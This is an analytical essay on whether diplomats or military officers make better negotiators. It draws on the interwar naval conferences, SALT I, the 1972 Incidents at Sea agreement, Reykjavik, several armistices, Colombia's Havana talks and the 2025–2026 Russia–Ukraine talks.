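David Lindsey's *Delegated Diplomacy* (2023) argues that governments keep ambassadors, even though presidents can telephone each other, because they have trouble getting their messages believed. A leader often has reasons to bluff, and the other side knows it. An ambassador who has some sympathy for the country where she is posted has less reason to mislead it, so its officials can give her word more weight than her president's. On this account, the ideal ambassador's preferences lie between those of the two governments.

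Suppose an AI system built in country A breaks into a power company in country B, and A's president says it was an accident. He would say that even if it were deliberate. But if A's ambassador has spent four years in B's capital, and once warned officials there that a reassurance from her government was not worth much, they have some reason to believe her when she says this one is true. The disadvantage for A is that an ambassador who earned that trust must sometimes have pressed her government's position less hard than it wanted.

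Lindsey supports the argument with a dataset of more than 1,300 diplomats' biographies, drawn from declassified intelligence records, and with case studies of the American ambassadors in London and Berlin before and during the First World War. The London case also shows that a diplomat's sympathy for the other side can go too far. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, recalled that the ambassador, Walter Hines Page, once read him a protest from Washington, said he disagreed with it and suggested they consider together how to answer it. Page had Britain's trust, but it is unclear how Washington benefited from it.

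The best evidence that individual diplomats affect outcomes comes from Matt Malis's *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021). The State Department rotates its ambassadors about every three years, so when they leave depends mostly on the schedule rather than on relations with the host country. Malis used this rotation as a natural experiment and found that when the United States lost an ambassador's experience in a country, its exports to that country fell and the risk of a militarised dispute rose. The fixed schedule makes this result much less open to the selection problems that affect the studies of soldiers.

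Malis measured experience of a particular country, which people other than diplomats can also have. A defence attaché who had spent six years in Beijing might be more useful than a talented ambassador who arrived last month, and so might a finance minister who has met the same vice-premier many times. If trust grows through repeated dealing, the stronger lesson for AI talks may be to keep the same negotiators, rather than replace them as the United States did after the Geneva round.

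None of these studies compares a diplomat with a military officer in the same negotiating role. Horowitz and Stam's data cover the years in office of presidents, kings and prime ministers, who could order an attack, whereas a colonel in a negotiation can only report to his government. Sechser and Kim studied governments, the experiments on hawks concern national leaders, and Lindsey and Malis studied ambassadors, most of whom have many duties besides negotiating treaties. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about heads of delegation. The record of arms control talks, in which officers and diplomats have taken part together, is more relevant.

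## What happened when officers led arms control talks?

Between 1921 and 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan met three times to negotiate limits on their navies. The subject changed little and some of the same men came back, so the conferences come close to being one negotiation run several times with different people in charge. The conferences at Washington and London produced treaties, but the one at Geneva failed, and people have often blamed the admirals.

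| | Washington, 1921–22 | Geneva, 1927 | London, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the US | Secretary of State Hughes | Ambassador Gibson | Secretary of State Stimson |
| Head for Britain | Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister | William Bridgeman, the navy's civilian minister | Prime Minister MacDonald |
| Head for Japan | Admiral Kato, navy minister | Admiral Saito, governor-general of Korea | Wakatsuki, a former prime minister |
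| Main dispute | Battleships | Cruisers | Cruisers |
| Outcome | Treaty | No treaty | Treaty |

Only Japan sent an admiral as head of delegation, to one conference that succeeded and to Geneva, the one that failed. TIME magazine called Bridgeman, the head of the British delegation, an admiral when the Geneva talks opened, but he was a politician. If officers caused the Geneva talks to fail, they did so without formally leading the American or British side, although Rear Admiral Hilary Jones was a full delegate alongside Gibson, the American head.

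### Washington: most of the admirals lost

The dispute at Washington was about capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were then the largest warships. The General Board, senior officers who advised the American navy secretary, wanted the United States and Britain each to build up to 1,000,000 tons of them and Japan to 600,000. Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three stop building at about half those levels. The board protested in vain, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). Hughes announced his plan at the start, and 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes it as an anchor for the bargaining that followed.

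The treaty fixed the capital ship strength of the American, British and Japanese navies at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese naval planners had demanded 70 per cent of American strength but got 60. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure in return for an American promise to build no new naval bases or fortifications west of Hawaii. The US Navy's General Board also opposed that promise. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, had vowed to resign rather than surrender supremacy at sea to the United States, The National Interest recounts, but he was still in office in 1927.

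But a few officers helped the politicians. Hughes drew up his plan with advice from William Pratt, a captain on the General Board. Kato saw that mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American critique, credits Japan's success to a plan that statesmen and naval strategists had prepared together. Kato was both a statesman and a naval strategist, so he could agree to a ratio that his planners disliked and then make the navy accept it.

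Hughes also had the easier subject. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but let each country build as many as it liked.

### Geneva: who sank the cruiser talks?

Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and navies used them to scout for the battle fleet and protect merchant shipping. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted large, long-range cruisers with eight-inch guns. The British had bases around the world and long trade routes, so they wanted many cruisers, preferably small ones with six-inch guns. Hugh Gibson proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British asked for seventy cruisers, or about 600,000 tons.

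Admiral John Jellicoe defended the figure of seventy cruisers by calculating how they would be used. The battle fleet needed 25, which left 45 to protect trade. Twelve of these would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, and the other 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one ship for every 2,500 miles. In *Peace And Disarmament*, Fanning (1994) points out that this mainly showed seventy cruisers would not be enough either.

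The best evidence against the admirals comes from the American delegation's cables. Gibson drafted one suggesting that the United States settle for fifteen large cruisers instead of twenty-five, but Jones and Rear Admiral Frank Schofield talked him out of sending it. Schofield told a colleague that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference" rather than sacrifice national interests. Later the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that would have allowed Britain and the United States up to 500,000 tons each of cruisers and other surface auxiliaries, with no more than twelve large cruisers apiece. The first draft of the American cable about it included reasons for making concessions, but Schofield rewrote the cable without them. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg therefore received a recommendation to reject the compromise, with little argument for accepting it.

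An officer who controls what the principal reads can do a lot of damage to a negotiation, but in this case the principal, Calvin Coolidge, does not seem to have wanted a compromise much. During the cruiser dispute he telegraphed from South Dakota, where he was spending the summer, that "what is needed is not excuse or soft words". After the British and Japanese made their offer, he wrote to Kellogg that the United States could be content with having made a fair proposal and leave others responsible for rejecting it.

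The British government also passed up a chance for an agreement. Bridgeman and his fellow delegate, Lord Cecil, thought they were close to a deal when the Cabinet called them home. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had persuaded the prime minister to recall them. He opposed granting the Americans equal strength in cruisers and argued that a breakdown would do Britain little harm. Beatty sided with him, and together they won over the Cabinet. Cecil resigned from the government in disgust a few days after the conference ended.

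Poor preparation is another explanation. *The First London Naval Conference, 1927–1930* (2024) blames both governments for paying too little attention and largely avoiding preliminary talks, which would have exposed the disagreement over cruisers. It also says that naval officers were too prominent in the American delegation. These explanations overlap, since Beatty had advised against preliminary talks. He wanted to open with a surprise, as Hughes had done. Contemporaries also suspected William Shearer, a lobbyist for American shipbuilders, but Fanning concludes that he made little difference.

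American, British and Japanese officers had also opposed the terms at the Washington conference, and the politicians had signed a treaty anyway, so naval opposition cannot by itself explain why Geneva failed. Fanning attributes the difference to how much the heads of government wanted an agreement. That seems mostly right, although cruisers were also harder to negotiate because the two largest navies needed different ships. The admirals probably made a compromise less likely, but they had so much influence because Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, left the matter largely to others.

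The officers at Geneva could agree on ships that mattered less to their governments. In early July their technical committee tentatively limited ordinary destroyers to 1,500 tons, submarines to 1,800 tons, and the guns on both to five inches. Fanning describes these agreements as benchmarks for the 1930 treaty.

### London: a treaty over the navies' objections

After Geneva, governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise, according to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*. Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, who had both come to power in 1929, began settling the cruiser dispute before the conference met. By September the British had lowered their demand from seventy cruisers to fifty. MacDonald would allow the Americans eighteen large cruisers, but the General Board wanted at least twenty-one.

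Hoover summoned the board to the White House on 11 September to argue about it. Its members returned to their offices without giving way, and three senior officials followed them there, the last being Secretary of State Henry Stimson. That evening the board accepted the British total but still insisted on the three extra ships.

Like Hughes, Stimson then found an officer who shared his aims. He chose Pratt, who by now commanded the United States Fleet. Jones came to London only as an adviser. Braisted recounts that when Pratt asked Jones why he had made no recommendation to the delegation, Jones replied that nobody had asked for one. The delegation settled for eighteen large cruisers. Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, privately agreed that the Americans would delay the last three, which in practice gave Japan 70 per cent of American strength in these ships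 until 1936. Pratt knew about these talks but had instructions not to tell the other naval advisers.

Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it. The Japanese navy's anger was more dangerous. Fanning notes that Admiral Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister and a delegate, lacked the authority Kato had over his fellow officers in 1922 and could not quiet them. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the following year. Japan walked out of the next London conference, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The economic depression and the conflict in China probably did more to end naval arms control than the choice of negotiators. But a government that overrules its officers to get a treaty still needs them to accept it, and Kato was more useful than any diplomat in securing that acceptance.

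The London conference is also weaker evidence against making admirals delegates than it seems, because Hoover and MacDonald both wanted a treaty and had resolved most of the cruiser dispute before the delegates arrived. They might have got the same result with Jones as a full delegate.

### SALT I: the generals kept the numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were the first long negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles. They began in November 1969 and led to two agreements in May 1972. Gerard Smith, the civilian director of the American arms control agency, led the US delegation throughout, according to Russian Life (2007). Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation.

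Semenov knew little about the weapons he was negotiating over. At one session he confused the American Minuteman missile with the far larger Soviet SS-9, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on his delegation, interrupted to correct him. Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet military hardware, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues". Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, found it hardly conceivable that a Soviet officer would suggest this to an American.

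The Soviet military guarded its information closely. During SALT I, both delegations worked from American figures for Soviet missiles, and Moscow supplied its own official figures only in the next round of talks, SALT II. A former Soviet official recalled that people in the Foreign Ministry "knew very little about what was going on in our military thinking", according to a transcript from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

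A head of delegation in that position cannot judge how much a proposed limit would hurt his own side. He has to ask the general, who can make a limit look ruinous or harmless by choosing what to tell him. Ogarkov therefore had more power than his place in the delegation suggested, but he did not have the last word. A Politburo commission set up in 1969 supervised the negotiations, according to Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in Soviet decision-making on arms control. The defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB were all represented on it.

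Smith knew the weapons much better than Semenov did, but he didn't always know what his own government was negotiating. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was holding separate, secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive missiles, where the United States was ahead, and the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defences, where Soviet engineers were making progress. According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the two governments agreed in May 1971 to work at the same time on a permanent treaty on defences and some restrictions on offensive weapons. Smith heard about the deal only shortly before the announcement.

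The secret channel broke a deadlock that had lasted a year and a half. But it left unclear whether the restrictions would cover missiles on submarines. Smith's experts would surely have asked about this, and the delegations had to reopen the question.

Kissinger also limited what the delegation could try. One idea was to ban tests of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A member of the American side told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials later said they believed their government would have accepted a test ban. Kissinger doubted it, but in this account he "wasn't sure enough to let us try". The Soviet officials may have been wrong about what their leaders would have accepted, but Smith couldn't find out under his mandate.

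### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

On 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements in Moscow, the two countries signed a separate agreement covering their navies. American and Soviet warships had followed each other at close range throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier after flying low past it. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970.

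John Warner, the civilian under secretary of the navy, headed the American delegation, and Admiral Vladimir Kasatonov, deputy commander of the Soviet navy, headed the other. State Department officials took part, but naval officers did most of the work. They needed only two rounds, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. The agreement told the captains and pilots of both countries to:

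- keep a safe distance when watching the other side's ships, and stay out of the way of its formations;
- not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at those ships;
- not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge;
- approach ships and aircraft with the greatest caution, without simulated attacks or aerobatics over ships;
- signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together.

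The two governments also had to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where it could send them, and both could still spy. The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement left each captain to judge what distance was safe. Verification was fairly simple, because a crew could photograph a ship that nearly rammed theirs.

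Naval officers met every year, alternately in Moscow and Washington, to review the agreement. They went through each incident from the past year, often with photographs or film, and argued about who had broken which rule. Between meetings, complaints went through the naval attachés at the embassies. The officers had usually commanded ships, so they could tell a reckless manoeuvre from a clumsy one. They met in private, and neither side gained much by making speeches. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1985 a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, which delayed that year's meeting by several months.

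American naval officials reported that dangerous incidents became much less common, but the figures came from their own navy, which was proud of the agreement, and nobody knows how many collisions there would have been without it. Both governments were also trying to improve relations in 1972 anyway. But the reviews continued when relations became much worse, and both navies repeatedly renewed the agreement, which suggests they found it useful.

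The officers could not settle every dispute at sea. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships, the Yorktown and the Caron, in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters there, and Moscow denied that they had one. The two foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, resolved the legal dispute the following year with a joint interpretation of the rules.

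### Why did a similar arrangement with China achieve less?

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for annual meetings between officers, with working groups on safety at sea and in the air. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days after they made an emergency landing. In 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, in the South China Sea.

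One weakness of the 1998 agreement was that it mainly arranged meetings, whereas the 1972 agreement set out what captains must not do. An American officer who complained about a dangerous approach could not point to a paragraph in the 1998 agreement that the Chinese pilot had broken. The two defence ministries adopted rules for encounters in 2014, but these were not legally binding.

The two governments also disagreed about whether the American ships and aircraft should have been there at all. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that international law permits it. A Chinese officer instructed to treat a surveillance flight as a provocation could reasonably say that it would be safest for the aircraft to stay away, and his American counterpart had no authority to agree.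 From the beginning, the officers faced the same kind of dispute that had arisen in the Black Sea, but no ministers resolved it for them as Baker and Shevardnadze had.

China and the United States also faced unequal danger at sea. Soviet and American ships had harassed each other all over the world, so each navy stood to gain from restraint by the other. But in 1998 Chinese warships rarely operated near the United States, so better rules would mostly have made American surveillance of China safer. The growth of the Chinese navy may have weakened this argument since.

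Beijing has also suspended military meetings when it was angry. It cut off the maritime talks, among other contacts, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Officers cannot get used to dealing with each other if their governments keep suspending their talks.

Officers ran the meetings in both cases, so their profession can't explain the difference. Clearer rules, more equal risks and political protection all favoured the earlier agreement, but two cases are too few to say which mattered most.

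### One night at Reykjavik

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. After the first day they told their advisers to work overnight on arms control. Paul Nitze, a 79-year-old civilian who had been a delegate at SALT, headed the American group. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, sat opposite him. The Soviet group also included an experienced arms control diplomat, Viktor Karpov. The two groups began at eight in the evening and finished after six in the morning.

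Both leaders wanted to cut long-range nuclear weapons by about half, but the two sides disagreed about how. The Soviets proposed that each country halve every category of weapon. Nitze objected that this would preserve Soviet advantages wherever the Soviet Union had started with more. For example, if one country had 1,400 missiles of some kind and the other had 1,000, halving both would leave 700 and 500. Nitze wanted both countries to come down to the same number.

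At about two in the morning they stopped so that each could consult his superiors. Akhromeyev saw Gorbachev and came back ready to accept equal ceilings. By breakfast the group had agreed on ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, and had agreed to count a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead. The two ceilings went into START I, the treaty Gorbachev and George Bush signed in 1991.

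Akhromeyev probably made this easier. He knew the Soviet arsenal in a way Semenov had not, and nobody in the General Staff could complain that a diplomat had given away missiles he didn't understand. But Gorbachev had already decided on deep cuts before Reykjavik, and Akhromeyev still had to ask him before changing the Soviet position. Karpov might have got the same answer if he had been the one to ask at two in the morning.

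The advisers could not agree on medium-range missiles, so the leaders negotiated that issue themselves on Sunday. They reached a tentative deal to remove these missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. The summit then broke down over missile defence. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its research on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Nitze and Akhromeyev were unlikely to find a formula that settled this, because Reagan regarded the programme as a promise to the American public and Gorbachev would not accept the cuts without limits on it. The two countries did not sign a treaty with the 6,000-warhead limit until five years later.

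### What officers could settle, and what they couldn't

Officers had their clearest success with rules of conduct between forces they commanded. The navies that signed in 1972 could order their captains to follow the rules right away, and no government had to give up any ships. The rules still needed political approval, and they worked much less well with China, where the governments hadn't agreed that both sides had a right to be in the area.

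Talks to limit the forces themselves have gone differently. Officers supplied facts that nobody else had, and Akhromeyev could bargain over numbers once Gorbachev had chosen to cut. But the officers at Geneva were deciding the future of their own ships, and Ogarkov's army, which kept its figures secret even from its own diplomats, had little reason to help Semenov limit its missiles. Political leaders had to decide how much strength to give up, and then make sure the people who knew the details helped them do it. A civilian continued to lead the American delegation in later nuclear talks, including those on New START in 2010.

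No matter who negotiated, political leaders decided questions of status or political purpose, such as whether Britain would accept the United States as an equal at sea and whether Reagan would give up his missile defences.

This doesn't show that officers negotiate rules of conduct better than diplomats would, since such rules require less of both sides. The cases are also famous, and there may have been less notable failures in talks between navies that few historians have studied. The cases do suggest that the choice of officer can matter as much as the choice between an officer and a diplomat. At the 1930 conference, Pratt and Jones, two admirals from the same navy, gave Stimson opposite advice about the same three cruisers.

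## What do peace processes show about who should lead?

In arms control, officers did best when negotiating rules for forces they commanded. Peace talks are a harder test, because those forces are usually still fighting. The talks also go through stages, and governments have often sent different people to each.

A ceasefire is an agreement to stop shooting. It may last three days or cover a single town, and it leaves both armies where they stand. An armistice is a fuller military agreement that ends the fighting along the whole front. It usually draws a line between the armies, sets up a body to monitor it and arranges for prisoners to go home. A political settlement deals with what the war was about, such as who owns the land, who governs it and whether the two sides recognise each other.

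If two countries are fighting over a valley, a ceasefire stops the shooting. An armistice draws a line through the middle of the valley and places observers along it. Only a settlement determines which country owns the valley. Journalists may call all three "peace deals", so a general who arranged a weekend ceasefire can look more successful than a diplomat who spent ten years failing to settle the border.

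A commander-in-chief can by long custom sign an armistice on his own authority if its terms are military, but he can't cede territory. This is one reason officers often appear at the start of peace talks but rarely at the end. It also creates a selection effect, because officers tend to get the questions that governments are readiest to settle.

### Korea: two years and one question

The Korean armistice talks opened at Kaesong in July 1951, when the front had settled near where the war began. Vice Admiral Charles Turner Joy led the delegation of the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea. General Nam Il, chief of staff of the North Korean army, led the other side's delegation, which included two Chinese generals. Every full delegate was an officer. Washington had told Joy's superior, General Matthew Ridgway, to keep to military questions and avoid subjects such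 as Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations.

The officers had little freedom. China had sent Li Kenong, a deputy foreign minister who also ran military intelligence, and the diplomat Qiao Guanhua to direct the Communist delegation from behind the scenes. They answered to Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai in Beijing, and Mao consulted Stalin on the larger decisions. Joy received his instructions from Washington through Tokyo.

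The delegates took more than two weeks to agree on an agenda. The Communist side wanted to discuss the withdrawal of all foreign troops, and Joy replied that this was a political matter. They settled on five items:

1. the agenda itself;
2. a line between the armies, with a demilitarised zone;
3. arrangements for the ceasefire, including a body to supervise it;
4. prisoners of war;
5. recommendations to the governments concerned.

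The fifth item let the officers pass the question of foreign troops to somebody else without having to answer it.

The talks were slow and often bad-tempered. At one meeting in August 1951 the two delegations stared at each other in silence for over two hours. But by the end of November they had agreed that the line would follow the front, and in February 1952 they agreed to recommend a political conference within three months of an armistice. By May they disagreed only about the prisoners.

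The Geneva Convention of 1949 requires countries to send prisoners home without delay once fighting ends, and China and North Korea demanded that. But many men in the UN Command's camps did not want to go. Some were South Koreans whom the North had conscripted, and others had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the Communists took them into their own army. President Truman decided not to return anyone by force. The UN side first suggested that about 116,000 would go home, then reduced the figure to 70,000 after questioning the prisoners in April 1952. Rival gangs ran many of the compounds, however, and prisoners could not always answer freely.

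No officer on either side could have compromised, because Truman had made the policy a matter of principle, and for Mao, thousands of Chinese soldiers choosing Taiwan would be a public rejection of his revolution. Joy was less attached to the principle than Truman was, and later complained that it had prolonged the war by more than a year and kept the UN Command's own men captive for an extra year.

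The talks stopped altogether in October 1952. India proposed at the United Nations that a neutral commission take charge of the prisoners who refused to go home. Stalin died the following March, and within weeks Zhou agreed in principle to hand such prisoners to a neutral state. The officers then worked out the details and signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. Nearly half of American casualties in the war came after the talks began.

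Diplomats might have avoided the staring, but the dispute over prisoners, which delayed the armistice for more than a year, came from the governments. South Korea also shows that a place in the talks doesn't guarantee a government's support. One of its generals sat on the UN delegation, but its president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice, freed about 27,000 prisoners in June 1953 to try to wreck it, and never signed.

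The political conference met in Geneva in April 1954. Foreign ministers led the delegations, and after seven weeks they gave up on Korea. They could not agree on who would supervise elections for the whole country, or on when foreign troops would leave. There is still no peace treaty. The officers had completed the armistice partly by leaving the hardest question to the diplomats, so the different results don't show that officers negotiate better. Nam Il took part in both negotiations, and uniting the country was no easier when he came to Geneva as North Korea's foreign minister.

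### Rhodes: a colonel on one side, a diplomat on the other

Ralph Bunche, an American UN official, became acting mediator between Israel and its Arab neighbours after Jewish extremists murdered his predecessor, Folke Bernadotte, in September 1948. He brought Egypt and Israel together on Rhodes in January 1949, and they signed an armistice six weeks later.

Colonel Mohammed Seif el-Din headed the Egyptian delegation, with foreign ministry officials to advise him. Walter Eytan, the director-general of Israel's foreign ministry, headed the Israeli one, with Yigael Yadin, the army's chief of operations, beside him. Having an officer lead one side and a diplomat lead the other does not seem to have caused much trouble. Both delegations had people who could read a military map and people who could draft an agreement.

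Bunche did much of the work that people tend to credit to heads of delegation. He met each side separately before bringing them together, had them agree on small things first, and wrote compromise texts himself when they were stuck. He also had an advantage, because Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian brigade of about 4,000 men at Faluja and Egypt badly wanted the men back.

The armistice agreement between Egypt and Israel states that the armistice line is not a political or territorial boundary and that military considerations alone dictated its terms. This mattered to Egypt, which did not recognise Israel. An Egyptian government could say that a colonel had signed a military document and that nothing else had changed. A foreign minister's signature would have been harder to present that way. Having an officer sign helped to show that the deal was limited, although people usually see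 military negotiators as a sign of toughness.

Jordan's armistice followed in April. Jordanian officers met the Israelis at Rhodes, but King Abdullah negotiated the important terms in secret at his palace in Shuneh, where his Israeli visitors included Eytan and Yadin. Anyone who recorded only the formal talks would wrongly count this as an officer-led success for Jordan.

The armistices were meant to lead to peace. Later in 1949, a UN commission of diplomats tried to negotiate a peace at Lausanne, but the talks failed over refugees and borders. Peace talks that followed the Korean armistice also failed, in 1954, which suggests that both failures had more to do with the issues being negotiated than with who was negotiating.

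### Kilometre 101: the generals who went too fast

By late October 1973 the Israeli army had surrounded Egypt's Third Army near Suez, and tens of thousands of Egyptian soldiers were running short of food and water. Major General Aharon Yariv, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, met Lieutenant General Mohamed Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy, Egypt's chief of operations, at a marker on the desert road 101 kilometres from Cairo. The two generals got on well, although their countries had no diplomatic relations and had fought four wars.

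Their first task was to get supplies through to the trapped army. On 11 November they signed a six-point agreement covering the ceasefire, food and medicine, UN checkpoints on the road and an exchange of prisoners. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had worked out most of the text with the two governments, and the generals arranged the convoys and timetables to carry it out.

They then turned to the larger question of how to separate the armies. They discussed how far the Israelis might withdraw into Sinai, how wide a UN buffer zone should be and how many troops each side could keep near it. Kenneth Stein, a historian who interviewed both men for *Heroic Diplomacy* (1999), argues that they were making real progress when their governments stopped them. The talks broke off on 29 November.

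Kissinger wanted the peace conference opening in Geneva in December to have something to achieve. If the generals had already agreed on a withdrawal, the conference would have had little to do and the United States would have played a smaller part in the deal, so he urged the Israelis to slow Yariv down. Israel also had an election at the end of December, and its cabinet had not committed itself to what Yariv was suggesting in the tent. So it's unclear how close the two generals were to a deal, and an agreement may not be worth much if the negotiators have exceeded their mandates.

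Kissinger completed the deal in January 1974 by flying between the two governments, and the chiefs of staff signed it at Kilometre 101. It resembled what the generals had been discussing, except that Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, agreed to keep only 30 tanks east of the Suez Canal. Gamasy, by then chief of staff, wept when he heard. He was thinking about how to defend the strip, while Sadat wanted American help to get the rest of Sinai back. As president, Sadat could accept a military weakness in return for a political gain, which Gamasy had no authority to do, and it is hard to imagine him asking for such a trade.

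### Colombia: officers inside a civilian process

Colombia's government negotiated with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army, in Havana from 2012 to 2016. Humberto de la Calle, a lawyer and former vice-president, headed the government's delegation. Its full negotiators included two retired generals: Jorge Enrique Mora, who had commanded the armed forces, and Óscar Naranjo, who had led the national police. Both generals took part in talks on land reform and drugs as well as military matters.

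President Juan Manuel Santos had learned from the failure of talks that began in 1999. The government had given the FARC control of an area about the size of Switzerland, and the armed forces had no negotiator of their own. The defence minister resigned in protest in May 1999, and a number of generals offered to resign too. Santos put men the army trusted in the delegation and kept the size and doctrine of the armed forces off the agenda. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, he gave the army a part in the talks and less reason to block the result.

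Serving officers joined the talks in August 2014, when the government and the FARC set up a technical group on ending the conflict. General Javier Flórez gave up his post as chief of the joint staff to lead the government's half, which included officers from the army, navy, air force and police. They sat opposite FARC commanders, and some of the people in the group had spent years fighting each other. Together they worked out where the guerrillas would gather, how monitors would watch the ceasefire and how the fighters would hand over their weapons.

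The main delegations announced the result in June 2016. About 7,000 guerrillas would assemble in 23 zones and eight smaller camps, and the government, the FARC and the UN would monitor them jointly. The FARC had handed over its individual weapons by the end of June 2017.

Most participants judged the technical group a success. Dag Nylander, Rita Sandberg and Idun Tvedt worked on the talks for Norway, one of the two guarantor countries, and their *Designing Peace* (2018) credits the group with building confidence between the two forces. Mora was much less content with the process as a whole, and in a later memoir he criticised the agreement and the way civilians had run the talks. A government that appoints a general to reassure the army should probably be prepared for him to disagree with it.

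These are mostly participants' judgements, and nobody can say how the talks would have gone without the officers. The army was also much stronger in 2012 than in 1999, and the FARC weaker, so the army may have been calmer because it had less to fear.

Lawyers, not officers, solved the most difficult problem in Havana, which was how to punish war crimes. The negotiators were stuck on it for over a year. In 2015, six lawyers, three chosen by each side, worked out a plan for a special court with reduced sentences for people who confessed. Officers could hardly have done this, since soldiers faced trial too. The officers' contribution seems to be better evidence for giving a defined problem to people who understand it than for using soldiers in particular.

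The generals did not win over the public either. In October 2016 voters rejected the agreement by less than half a percentage point, and the government had to revise it and take it through Congress.

### Russia and Ukraine: the same dispute under different heads

The recent talks between Russia and Ukraine come closest to an experiment, because Russia changed the head of its delegation twice while its main demand stayed the same.

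| Round | Leading for Russia | Leading for Ukraine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, 16 May 2025 | Medinsky, presidential aide | Umerov, defence minister | Exchange of 1,000 prisoners each |
| Istanbul, 2 June 2025 | Medinsky | Umerov | Written peace terms swapped; more prisoner exchanges |
| Istanbul, 23 July 2025 | Medinsky | Umerov, now security council secretary | Exchange of at least 1,200 prisoners |
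| Abu Dhabi, 23–24 January 2026 | Admiral Kostyukov, head of military intelligence | Umerov | No agreement announced |
| Abu Dhabi, 4–5 February 2026 | Kostyukov | Umerov | Exchange of 157 prisoners each |
| Geneva, 17–18 February 2026 | Medinsky | Umerov | Reported progress on monitoring a ceasefire |
| Abu Dhabi, 10–11 November 2026 | Medinsky | Umerov, now head of foreign intelligence | "Large-scale" prisoner exchange |

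Rustem Umerov, a civilian, has changed jobs more than once without leaving the talks. Online.ua's *The third round of talks between Ukraine and Russia ended in Istanbul* confirms that he and Vladimir Medinsky led all three rounds of 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Trilateral meeting begins in Abu Dhabi* (2026) lists him first among the Ukrainians for November 2026 but does not identify anyone as the head.

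The United States joined the talks in January 2026 as mediator. Its lead negotiators are Steve Witkoff, a property developer, and Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. Their authority comes from their closeness to Trump, and neither is a career diplomat or a soldier.

The Russian team's membership changed less than its leadership. Igor Kostyukov had already sat on Medinsky's delegation in Istanbul in May 2025, beside a deputy defence minister and a deputy foreign minister, according to *Sham dialogue* (2025), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW. Interfax-Ukraine names him as a member again in November 2026. He has diplomatic as well as military experience. ThePrint's *Factbox-Who is leading Russia’s delegation at the Ukraine talks in Abu Dhabi?* (2026) notes that he once served as a military diplomat.

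In January, however, his delegation consisted entirely of military officials, according to the Kremlin's spokesman (Hrabchuk and Manenkov, 2026, *Three-way-talks between Ukraine, Russia and U.S. held in Abu Dhabi*). Ukraine sent the chief of its general staff, Andrii Hnatov, and Kyrylo Budanov, who had run military intelligence before heading the president's office. The Americans brought General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, a civilian. Axios' *U.S.-Russia-Ukraine trilateral talks to end war made progress, U.S. officials say* (2026) reports that the Russians and Ukrainians also met without the Americans.

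The tone seems to have improved. An anonymous source quoted by Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, recalled "hour-long sermons" about past conquests at earlier meetings, whereas the outlet reports that Kostyukov's officers discussed deadlines and guarantees. But what the negotiators could settle still depended on the subject. Ukrinform's *Abu Dhabi Talks* (2026), from Ukraine's state news agency, says that the military representatives tried to work out how to separate the armies, while the diplomats got stuck on the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia wants Ukrainian troops to leave.

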